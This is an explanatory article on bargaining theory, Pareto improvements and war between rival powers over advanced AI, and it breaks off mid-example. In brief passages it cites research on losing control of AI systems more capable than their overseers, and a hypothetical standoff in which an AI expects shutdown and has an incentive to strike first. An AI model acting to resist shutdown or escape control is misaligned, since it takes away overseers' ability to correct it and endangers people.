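# Pareto improvements and transition paths in strategic bargaining over advanced AI

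## Bargaining, costly conflict and what advanced AI changes

Strategic bargaining over advanced AI is the open or tacit negotiation in which rival states and companies settle who builds the most capable AI systems, on what terms, and who gets what from them. Advanced AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. Such systems could make nearly everyone richer, but they could also give one state power over the rest, start a war, or escape human control. Researchers ask whether rivals can find, and then carry out, a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves at least one actor better off and none worse off than a stated baseline. Most of their tools come from the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash founded in 1950 and the theory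 of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

### Dividing a prize of 1

Suppose two powers, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1, such as territory or the income from a new technology. Assume for now that each side values its share at face value, so half the prize is worth 0.5. The feasible outcomes are the pairs of shares that add up to 1 or less. The pair (0.3, 0.3) is feasible but wastes 0.4 that could have gone to either side. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no actor can gain without another losing, which here means the pairs that add up to exactly 1.

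The disagreement point is what each side expects to get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can cause disagreement by refusing. Neither side will therefore accept less than its disagreement payoff. The surplus is what remains to divide after each party has received that payoff. If the total is 1 and A and B would each get 0.2 without a deal, the surplus is 0.6.

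Nash's bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises (x − dA)(y − dB), where x and y are the two parties' payoffs and dA and dB are their payoffs if they fail to agree. When each party's payoff equals its share, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Suppose A and B are dividing a total of 1. If each has a disagreement payoff of 0.2, each gets 0.5. If A's disagreement payoff rises to 0.4, the surplus shrinks to 0.4 and A gets 0.4 plus half of that, or 0.6. A could also get 0.6 by reducing B's disagreement payoff to 0, since the surplus would then be 0.8 and A would get 0.2 plus 0.4. Even a party that fully expects a deal therefore has reason to spend resources on improving its own disagreement payoff and damaging its rival's.

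Nash listed four properties a solution ought to have and proved that only this formula has them all. The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier; parties in identical positions get identical payoffs; the units used to measure payoffs make no difference; and if some of the options the parties passed over disappear, they keep their original choice. The last property is the most disputed. The outcome also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. In an example that Kıbrıs works through, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high. If neither side minds risk, they settle on 1/2. If the candidate is averse to risk, so that it values a tariff of t at the square root of t, they settle on 1/3.

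The first of the four properties assumes that the parties do reach the frontier. Wars are a standing reminder that they often do not.

### Why rational states fight at all

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the observation that wars are costly but still happen. Suppose A and B go to war if they can't agree on how to divide a prize worth 1. A wins the whole prize with probability p; otherwise B wins it. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, so A's expected payoff from war is p − a and B's is 1 − p − b. Any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better than war for both. These divisions make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of fighting.

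If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Nash's solution splits the surplus of 0.2 equally, which gives A 0.6. If A rearms and p rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide. In *Paradigm Shift*, an essay on how this theory displaced older ones in the study of war, Lake and Wan (2025) draw the general lesson that power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war.

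Fearon argues that explaining war requires comparing it with the settlements states could reach without fighting. The older view, that states fight when victory is worth more than it costs, leaves out this comparison. In this example, A expects a net gain of 0.5 from fighting but would prefer a peaceful settlement that gives it 0.55.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, though Fearon says Hitler may have been an exception. If the sides are averse to risk, the range is wider. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Fearon thinks states can nearly always pay each other or link one issue to another, although this assumption looks the weakest of the three, since two princes cannot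 share a throne. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Where leaders treat an issue as indivisible, Fearon suspects domestic politics is more to blame than the issue itself.

That leaves two main explanations for war between rational sides. One is hidden information, where each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, where an agreement fails because the others know that one party will later have reason to break it. Fearon sets aside two other explanations, that leaders are irrational and that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thinks the second is very important in practice. Lake and Wan call doubts about leaders' rationality the major challenge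 to the whole theory.

### What advanced AI changes

Advanced AI could make the prize far larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

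A larger prize does not by itself make peace easier. Fearon's a and b measure the costs of war relative to the stakes, so if the prize grows a thousandfold while the damage from war stays the same, the bargaining range in the example shrinks from a fifth of the prize to a five-thousandth. Abundance helps if war would destroy the larger prize as well, or if extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2024) makes the second argument. To parties with today's holdings, the difference between getting half and getting nine tenths of a thousandfold expansion looks small beside the gain from getting either.

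Power could also shift faster and further than rivals are used to. AI systems already help to build their successors, and Rendall and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that this process could accelerate into an "intelligence explosion", a run of self-reinforcing advances. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive. In the example, p might go from 0.6 to 0.9 between rounds of talks. The other side might not notice the change, because satellites can count missiles and aircraft but cannot show what a model in a data centre can do.

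### Decisive strategic advantage

The extreme case of such a shift is a decisive strategic advantage, where one actor is superior enough to impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use nearly the same definition and stress that the position must last indefinitely. In the example, p goes to 1 and a goes to 0. A then has no reason to accept less than the whole prize, and no one can punish A for breaking earlier agreements. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, suggests that a country with superintelligence might gain this advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, by inventing and deploying new "wonder weapons", or by undermining its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If only one country develops superintelligence, Delaney thinks it has a more than 50% chance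 of gaining such an advantage, though this is a personal estimate not based on a model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival equipped with today's systems but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. To overwhelm a rival, the leader therefore needs a wide lead as well as very advanced AI.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroys all of its adversary's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Cheap decoys would make this harder.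 No missile shield would stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a minuscule economy and less than half of South Korea's population.

Fearon's point fits his earlier model. Nuclear weapons keep A's cost of war (*a*) high even when its probability of winning (*p*) is high. If A is certain to win but retaliation would cost it 0.8, war is worth only 0.2 to A, and A has reason to accept far less than everything. Fearon says that where the two sides settle in that wide range depends on which of them will run the greater risk of escalation. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the two analysts add that a 95% effective first strike would still leave Russia or China enough weapons to inflict vast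 damage.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, argues the opposite. It claims that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build the infrastructure for a disarming strike quickly and cheaply, while weaker states struggled to build countermeasures in time. This is a more serious challenge than an appeal to unimaginable weapons, because it requires only quantity and speed. The leader would still face the problem Fearon raises, that an untested plan has to work the first time. But his confidence in countermeasures assumes that the weaker side has time to put them in place, and a fast takeoff would make that less likely.

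A swift and safe victory over a well-armed nuclear state looks unlikely, though not impossible. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument offers them little reassurance unless an ally's weapons protect them. Fear of a rival's decisive advantage could also lead to war, even if the fear is mistaken. Patell and Guest note that a government may be tempted to launch a preventive attack, meaning one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, if it fears that the rival is about to gain such an advantage and would use it to end the government's independence.

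### Shared disasters and new means of enforcement

In Fearon's model one side always wins the prize, but advanced AI could leave everyone without it. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war as the familiar dangers of an arms race, and add a new danger that racing states could lose control of AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Fearon worries more about AI that helps individuals and small groups design deadly pathogens. Either disaster would lower both sides' payoffs from disagreement. Suppose that failure to agree leads to war and also carries a one-in-five chance that both sides lose the prize, and that an agreement would remove this risk. War is then worth 0.38 to A and 0.22 to B, and the bargaining range doubles in width from 0.2 to 0.4, so on paper the shared danger makes a deal easier to find.

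AI might also help the parties find and keep a deal. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes negotiation tools that could test vast numbers of possible agreements before proposing one, and verification systems that could monitor compliance impartially. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might also let countries bind themselves to promises. These are still mostly prospects, but AI itself is already hard to police. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a state's military and economic secrets.

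### Who the actors are, and what they can reach

"A and B" usually stand for the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and are at the forefront of AI development. Companies build the AI systems, but Patell and Guest argue that governments can buy them, citing American military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also see no difference between a company and its government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the private laboratory DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Members of the public would suffer most of the harm from a war or an accident but have the least direct say in the bargaining.

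AI systems may eventually belong on the list of parties. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers AI systems that fail to reach an agreement with one another and end up much worse off than if they had. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects people to shut it down. Each side has an incentive to strike first, even though both would rather cooperate. Whether an AI system counts as a party or a tool depends on whether it has goals of its own that an agreement could serve.

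An end state that most of these actors would prefer to a race or a war is not hard to describe, because they have so much to gain and so much to lose. Delaney argues that if the country that built superintelligence could guarantee to share the resulting wealth and leave others alone, its rivals would find that far more attractive than risking nuclear war. Drexler defines "Paretotopian" outcomes as accessible futures that a wide range of actors would strongly prefer. Accessibility is the demanding condition. An outcome is accessible only if some sequence of steps leads to it, and each step is better for every actor able to block it than that actor's best alternative. Today, A and B may both prefer a division of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B to war, yet still fight if the first step towards that division would leave B too weak to keep its 0.4.

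## What counts as a Pareto improvement between rival actors

A division that A and B both prefer to war may still leave one of them with less than it has today and may ruin a third country that neither consulted. Whether such a division is a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline, which actors count, when the comparison takes place, and whether actors care about being ahead of each other.

### The definition

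Let uᵢ(x) be actor i's payoff in outcome x, on that actor's own scale. A move from x to y is a Pareto improvement if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every actor and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one. Nobody has to weigh one actor's gain against another's, which is much of the definition's appeal to people who agree on little else.

An outcome can be on the Pareto frontier without being a Pareto improvement on the outcome it replaces. If A takes the whole prize of 1, the outcome is on the frontier, because any change would leave A with less. But it is not an improvement on a division of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, because B would lose its 0.4. An improvement can also fall short of the frontier, as when the actors move from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4) and still waste a fifth of the prize. For many pairs of outcomes, such as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), neither is an improvement on the other.

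Economists usually take payoffs to represent what an actor prefers. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that preferring something is different from benefiting from it. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better on the whole. Everyone can therefore prefer a change that benefits nobody. Preference and benefit may differ widely for governments, since a leader may prefer whatever brings prestige or another term in office.

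### Better than what?

Suppose A leads in AI and B is behind. A treaty would give A 55 and B 45. The table compares it with three baselines.

| Baseline | A | B | Is the treaty a Pareto improvement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 60 | 30 | No: A loses 5 |
| The race both expect without a treaty | 45 | 25 | Yes |
| An equal share of the treaty's total | 50 | 50 | No: B loses 5 |

Measuring a deal against today's position, as a leading power will be tempted to do, makes sense only if that position can last. If AI development will continue whatever anyone signs, a government that rejects a deal worth 55 because it now has 60 ends up with 45. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses the race as the baseline and so treats mutual restraint in AI as better for all the racers.

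The race is the right baseline for predicting whether A and B will sign, because it is what each gets by refusing. But the outcome of a race is a forecast, and A has reason to claim it expects 52 whatever it really thinks, because a party with a good alternative can demand more. Measuring from a fair share avoids this problem but requires agreement on what is fair. The United States and China would each get very different amounts depending on whether the split was equal, by population or by national income.

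A more serious problem with the no-deal baseline is that a party can deliberately make it worse. By this standard, handing money to an armed robber is a Pareto improvement if the alternative is being shot. In the example, suppose A spends 1 preparing to wreck B's data centres if B refuses A's terms, so that no deal would now leave A with 44 and B with 5. A then offers B 15 and keeps 85. Both prefer this to no deal, but B gets less than it has today and less than it would have got from an ordinary race.

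The obvious correction is to measure improvements against what would have happened if nobody had made threats. This works for open blackmail but helps less with AI, where the same act is often both an investment and a threat. A new data centre improves A's prospects and worsens B's, whatever A intended by building it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before anyone knows who will lead, describes how this could happen even under a treaty with an expiry date, as both sides may race for the strongest position before they renegotiate.

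### Whose losses count

Forethought's main example is a deal in which the United States and China divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win a decisive strategic advantage. The basic case for such deals is that every party improves its prospects by its own standards and "nobody else is hurt". The last condition is demanding. If the two powers divided all the advanced chips, and everything those chips make possible, and excluded every other country, the deal could easily be a Pareto improvement on a race, counting only those two actors.

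Whether the deal makes the other countries on the list worse off depends on what would have happened to them in the race. If one power would have won outright and taken everything, these countries lose nothing by the deal, and may gain from having two powers to play off against each other. If the race would have ended without a clear winner, leaving them their independence and share of trade, the deal makes them worse off.

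Shared danger complicates this. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that destroys everything everyone has, and the deal cuts the chance to 5%. A country with holdings of 10 can expect 8 from the race. Under the deal it can expect 95% of whatever the two powers leave it, so it is better off if they leave it more than about 8.4. The two powers could therefore take about 15% of what everyone else owns and still truthfully describe the result as a Pareto improvement on the race. The other countries might reasonably object that the two powers created the danger.

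Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, defend the interests of people who have no part in the bargaining. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

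Treating a state as a single actor hides conflicts inside it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite, and so keep more of the national output for itself. A treaty between two such regimes could benefit both governments and leave both populations worse off, so the fact that both signed it would be evidence of little beyond their leaders' interests.

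A pause might make both countries safer but wipe out the value of an AI developer. The company has no welfare apart from that of its owners, staff and customers, so counting its loss as well as theirs would count the same loss twice. But if it can block the pause, by lobbying or by moving abroad, the agreement still needs its consent. The actors whose consent an agreement needs therefore differ from those whose welfare matters. Future people are the clearest example, because their welfare matters but they cannot refuse an agreement. Decisions on this scale also change who will be born, so we often can't compare how a future person would fare under two policies, because that person would exist under only one of them.

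AI systems might eventually belong on the second list even if they never join the first. Bostrom and colleagues think some digital minds may come to have interests that matter morally. It could be hard to tell which ones, because they might have no face or voice to show distress. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that if they could vote, whoever made the most copies could swamp the electorate. A rule that no one may lose is even more vulnerable, since anyone able to create a single being whose interests a change would harm could use it to veto the change.

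The more people whose interests count, the rarer Pareto improvements become. If all eight billion people counted, hardly any policy would qualify, because a single loser would be enough to rule it out. One way to loosen the test is to judge a policy by people's prospects when it is adopted instead of by their actual results.

### Before or after the outcome is known

Economists call a comparison ex ante if it uses what people expect before an uncertainty resolves, and ex post if it uses what they actually get. In Forethought's numerical example, the winner of a race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side has an even chance of winning and cares about the order of magnitude of what it ends up with, so it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. A deal that guarantees each side 5,000 units is far better for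 both ex ante, but ex post it leaves the side that would have won with half of what it would have had.

This kind of regret is a weak objection. People whose houses never burn down don't conclude that insurance was a mistake. Forethought worries more about parties who later find that they reasoned poorly when they signed. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling through hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. Buyer and seller both preferred each sale to no sale, but a small number of insiders became enormously rich.

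Some proposals aim to do more than improve each agent's expected outcome. A safe Pareto improvement, for instance, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than they would have been under their original way of bargaining, whatever outcome that would have produced.

### When both sides expect to win

Ex ante comparison has a more serious problem when the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 100 to each side, losing is worth 0, and an even split is worth 90. If each side is 95% sure that it will win, each values the race at 95 and prefers it to the split. Moving from the split to the race is then a Pareto improvement under the definition.

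They cannot both be right. If A's true chance of winning is p, the race is worth 100p to A and 100(1 − p) to B, a total of 100, while the split gives them a total of 180. Both would gain from racing only if each had a better than 90% chance of beating the other.

Mongin coined the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on what to do that rests on incompatible reasons. His 1997 paper gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward, and the rest because they expect too little traffic to threaten a way of life they treasure. An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge once the people agree, and they do. *Philippe Mongin*, an article on the economist's life and work, illustrates the same idea with two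 sides that agree to go to war, each confident about the result.

Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another. People's preferences alone are not such reasons, because people may be expressing a taste or overlooking a consequence. The observer must therefore look at why people hold their preferences. In the bridge case they have opposite reasons, so their unanimity is no argument for the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

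Cases where two people agree on a choice for opposite reasons are common. Mongin shows that there are infinitely many such choices whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least two outcomes in opposite orders, provided events can be divided finely enough. Rivals in a race nearly always differ in both ways.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel. Each man values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. They propose that society should defer to unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that a society which follows this rule must form both its beliefs and its values as weighted combinations of its members'. In the race example, weighting A's and B's beliefs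 equally gives each side an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each, far less than the split.

Rivals seldom agree on probabilities, however, so a rule that waits for them to agree would ignore many perfectly good deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a looser condition. One option dominates another in their sense if two things hold:

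- Everyone whom the change affects prefers the first option, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief about the odds under which all of them would still prefer it.

In their example of a deal that passes, Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it 90% likely to succeed, while Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30%. The company would make $10 million or lose the initial $1 million. Agnes won't risk her own money, but Barry will put up the $1 million for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would also want it if Barry shared Agnes's optimism. A bet on the oil price fails if the two people have opposite forecasts and no aversion to risk, because no shared forecast would make both want it.

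The AI race fails the test for the same reason as the oil bet. The split would pass if A thought its chance of winning was 70% and B thought its own was 60%. Those forecasts contradict each other, but both sides would prefer the split, which is worth 90, and they would still prefer it if they both thought the odds were even. When each side is 95% sure of winning, neither wants the split, so it doesn't dominate the race either. Anyone trying to get them to accept it would first have to change their minds about the odds, and over-optimism is a standard reason bargaining fails.

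An observer can apply the second condition without knowing what anyone believes, as long as the observer knows how much each party values each outcome. Gilboa and colleagues imagine using it on investment funds that regulators require to justify their trades by a utility function fixed in advance. This advantage is smaller for states, because governments don't publish such functions. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also argue that the definition might be too narrow for actors who cannot put a definite probability on events. Most people who try to predict the winner of an AI race seem to be in that position.

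Agreement on the probabilities doesn't guarantee that a change everyone prefers is a real improvement either. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball in private and then put it back. Both draw white. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both report that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both reports can infer that both drew white, so the number is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to deferring to people who agree on the probabilities. They may all prefer an option that they would all reject if they shared their private information. For example, two AI developers might each see one worrying test result, dismiss it as a fluke and want to continue, even though seeing both results would persuade them both to stop.

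### Gains relative to a rival

So far A and B have cared only about their own results. Suppose instead that each subtracts a fraction k of its rival's gain from its own. If k is 0.5 and a deal brings A 60 and B 40, A values the deal at 60 − 20 = 40 and B values it at 40 − 30 = 10, so both still want it. If the deal brings A 70 and B 30, B values it at 30 − 35 = −5 and refuses, even though it would gain 30.

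In general, both sides gain only if each gets more than k/(1 + k) of the total. A's share must lie between a third and two thirds when k is 0.5, and between about 47% and 53% when k is 0.9. At k = 1 no Pareto improvement is possible, because any change that raises one side's payoff lowers the other's by the same amount. These limits don't depend on the size of the total, so when k is close to 1, a thousandfold expansion is as hard to divide as a tiny one. Drexler's "Paretotopian" futures therefore depend on k being fairly small.

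*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is a debate among political scientists about how far states think this way. Modern realists hold that states often find it harder to cooperate because they fear that others will gain more. Duncan Snidal's central result is that this fear matters less as the number of states grows. Joseph Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realists' argument through his choice of assumptions. Snidal answered with a further proof meant to show that his result does not depend on the disputed assumptions. Grieco found Robert Powell's model more constructive, though he thought it left out other reasons why states might be sensitive to relative gains.

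Snidal's result gives little reassurance when only two states lead AI development. Powell's approach is more useful because it links a state's concern about relative gains to the constraints it faces. A state that doesn't value superiority for its own sake will still mind a rival's larger gain if the rival could later use that gain against it. In that case the payoffs in the example are wrong, because B gets 30 now but may be defeated later. A guarantee against that defeat could make the deal a Pareto improvement again.

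No guarantee would help if B simply wants to be ahead. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most individuals don't value power this way and would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. The people who rise to lead great powers may be less likely to share this preference. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is motivated by fear or ambition, since either can lead to the same demands.

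### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looser tests for whether a change is worth making. In its usual form, a Kaldor-Hicks gain is a change whose winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. If A gains 100 by building superintelligence and B loses 30 as a result, that is a Kaldor-Hicks gain. It becomes a Pareto improvement only if A transfers at least 30 to B.

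A forecast that AI will multiply world output therefore shows at most that there will be enough to compensate everyone. Within a country, the difference between possible and actual compensation may not matter much, because the tax system can redistribute gains and the people who lose from one project may gain from the next. A and B share no tax system, and they may have no later project from which B could recover its loss. If A's gain includes a decisive strategic advantage, B will have no way to enforce its claim to the 30.

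It is also sometimes impossible to compensate people after they are harmed. Bostrom and colleagues note that a victim may be dead, or the party responsible may lack the funds. They propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider arranging compensation for people exposed to a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. They caution that careless use of the principle could discourage experiments and inventions that benefit others.

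### Bostrom's case for leaving everyone better off

The Risk Compensation Principle is part of a larger argument about how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's views on policy, whatever those views were to begin with. Bostrom and colleagues make this argument without defending any one moral theory. Their list of desirable features starts with efficiency, and they call an outcome inefficient if some other possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. They make most of their case for sharing the benefits under a separate heading, allocation.

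One reason to share the gains widely is that everyone will bear the risk. Another is that nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or when or where, and most people would rather have a secure share than a small chance of a fortune. Sharing the gains works like insurance, so it appeals to selfish people as well as generous ones.

The remaining reason is that generosity would take only a small share of a rich state's wealth. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of it could pay everyone on Earth a basic income of $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. At that scale, whether a super-rich state gives anything at all matters far more than whether it gives 0.1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

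This falls a little short of requiring Pareto improvements. Under what they call "universal benefit", everybody gets some share of the gains, but a worker who receives a modest dividend and loses a career and any say in government may still be worse off than before. They also allow that it might be best for one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage, if nothing else could stabilise the world against catastrophe. That may well be right, but the actor's rivals seem unlikely to consent.

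### Does this protect the powerful?

A requirement that nobody lose also protects those who already have wealth or power. Critics can fairly object that measuring losses from today's distribution treats it as an entitlement and gives its main beneficiaries a veto. The same objection can be made to Bostrom and colleagues, who recommend "continuity", which means, among other things, that the transition should not change the distribution of wealth and power more than necessary. Yet they acknowledge that if people swapped places at random, those who started out badly off would gain on average, at the expense of the elite.

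The definition of a Pareto improvement rules out losses but does not specify who should get the gains. Suppose A has 40 and B has 5, and a deal would raise the total to 1,000. Giving A 41 and B 959 is a Pareto improvement, and so is giving A 995 and B 5. If the actual division is closer to the second, the cause is A's bargaining power, which A would have under any other criterion too. A plan that leaves A worse off than it would be without a deal will not happen if A can block it, however just the plan is.

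Negotiating early could help the weaker side. Forethought argues that while the parties are still unsure who will come out ahead, each has reason to want terms that treat the loser well. Once they know, threats and outside options have more influence on the outcome. This is a good argument for early talks between rivals with comparable prospects, but a much weaker one when everyone already knows that one country will not win.

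The reply also works better for wealth than for power over others, which the powerful cannot give up without losing something. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The payment probably helped the act to pass. But the owners had a loss to compensate only if the starting point was the existing law. From any fair starting point, they owed compensation to the people they had enslaved.

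## How abundance and uncertainty about the winner make room for a deal

Rivals can agree more easily when taking everything would add little to what a fair share already gives them, and when each fears that it could end up with nothing. Advanced AI might create both conditions, because it could make the total to be divided so large that half is almost as good as the whole, and nobody yet knows who would win a race.

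### Why a larger prize weakens the motive to grab

Drexler made the argument from abundance in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a later article of the same name. He measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100.

Drexler makes the case mostly with diagrams, but a numerical example can also illustrate it. Suppose A and B each hold half of 1 unit, and each values its holdings at their base-10 logarithm. If the total grows to 1.5 and they share it equally, A goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and gains log₁₀(0.75/0.5) = 0.176. If A takes 90% instead, it gains a further log₁₀(0.9/0.5) = 0.255, so taking the larger share adds more than the growth did. If the total grows to 1,000, A gains 3.0 from an equal share, and taking 90% still adds only 0.255.

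A grab can also fail. Suppose failure leaves A with the 0.5 units it started with. If the total is 1.5, a successful grab gains A 0.431 and sharing gains it 0.176, so A should grab only if its chance of success is above 0.176/0.431, or 41%. If the total is 1,000, the threshold rises to 3/3.255, or 92%. The last row of the table shows the thresholds for an actor that values every unit of resources equally.

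| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from an equal share (log scale) | 0.176 | 3.0 |
| Extra gain from taking 90% (log scale) | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Grabbing pays above this chance of success (log scale) | 41% | 92% |
| Grabbing pays above this chance of success (face value) | 29% | 56% |

In the talk, Drexler concludes that, after accounting for risk, trying to take everything has a negative expected gain, so each party should aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. This holds for any actor less than 92% sure of success, which probably includes everyone today. An actor close to a decisive strategic advantage might be more confident than that.

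Abundance also leaves the victim of a grab better off. If the total is 1.5 and A takes 90%, B gets 0.15, less than a third of what it had. If the total is 1,000, the same 10% share gives B 100, which is 200 times what it had. Even this lopsided division is then a Pareto improvement on today, so B has less reason to go to war over it.

However, the size of the new total matters in this calculation only because a failed grab forfeits the growth. On a log scale, doubling the total adds the same amount to the value of every share, so it doesn't affect the choice between shares. Suppose a failed grab leaves A with 10% of the new total instead of its original 0.5. A should then grab if its chance of success is above 73%, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Abundance is therefore a good reason to avoid a war that could destroy the new wealth or shut the loser out of it, but a much weaker reason to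 avoid competing hard for chips or markets, where the loser still gets something.

### Drexler's own caveats

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that the logarithmic scale is crude. The scale treats a rise in personal income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal in value to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people earning $100,000 would care far more about the first. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on people's position when they choose. This helps the argument, because from today's position the difference between half and nine tenths of an enormous fortune looks even smaller than the logarithm implies.

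The prospect of abundance helps only if leaders face the whole expansion as a single decision, though. Drexler says a series of small decisions would be different. A thousandfold expansion is about 17 successive increases of 50%. If leaders decide separately at each increase, and lose only that increase if a grab fails, the threshold is 41% each time. AI systems improve one model at a time, so governments may well see the expansion as a series of small steps. Drexler says the prospect of abundance can change incentives only if people understand it in advance. In 2018 he thought officials could not yet discuss such a future seriously. He proposed unofficial talks to draft agreements that governments could take up once events had discredited business as usual.

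Status is another difficulty. Someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours gains nothing when everybody's wealth rises in proportion. Drexler thinks great abundance would ease this somewhat, because large gaps in wealth could coexist with high living standards for all. In the talk's example, the billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

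The security caveat is the most important, because a rival with 900 units can buy more weapons than one with 100, however comfortable life is on 100. Drexler says that defence can be made stable even when resources are very unequal. He calls this question central to whether Paretotopian outcomes are possible, but leaves the argument to other work. If defence cannot be made stable under such inequality, B cannot safely accept the 100 units.

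### When a larger future prize encourages fighting

A larger future prize can even make rivals more willing to fight now, if winning now would remove a competitor for good. Suppose A and B each value resources in proportion to the amount they get, and have a prize of 1 to divide today and a prize of G to divide later. If they keep the peace, each gets 0.5 now and half of G later, but must spend a fifth of the later share on arms to deter the other. Peace is worth 0.5 + 0.4G to each. If they fight now, they destroy 0.4 of today's prize, and the winner takes the remaining 0.6 and later the whole of G, with no rival left to arm against. If each is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 0.3 + 0.5G to each.

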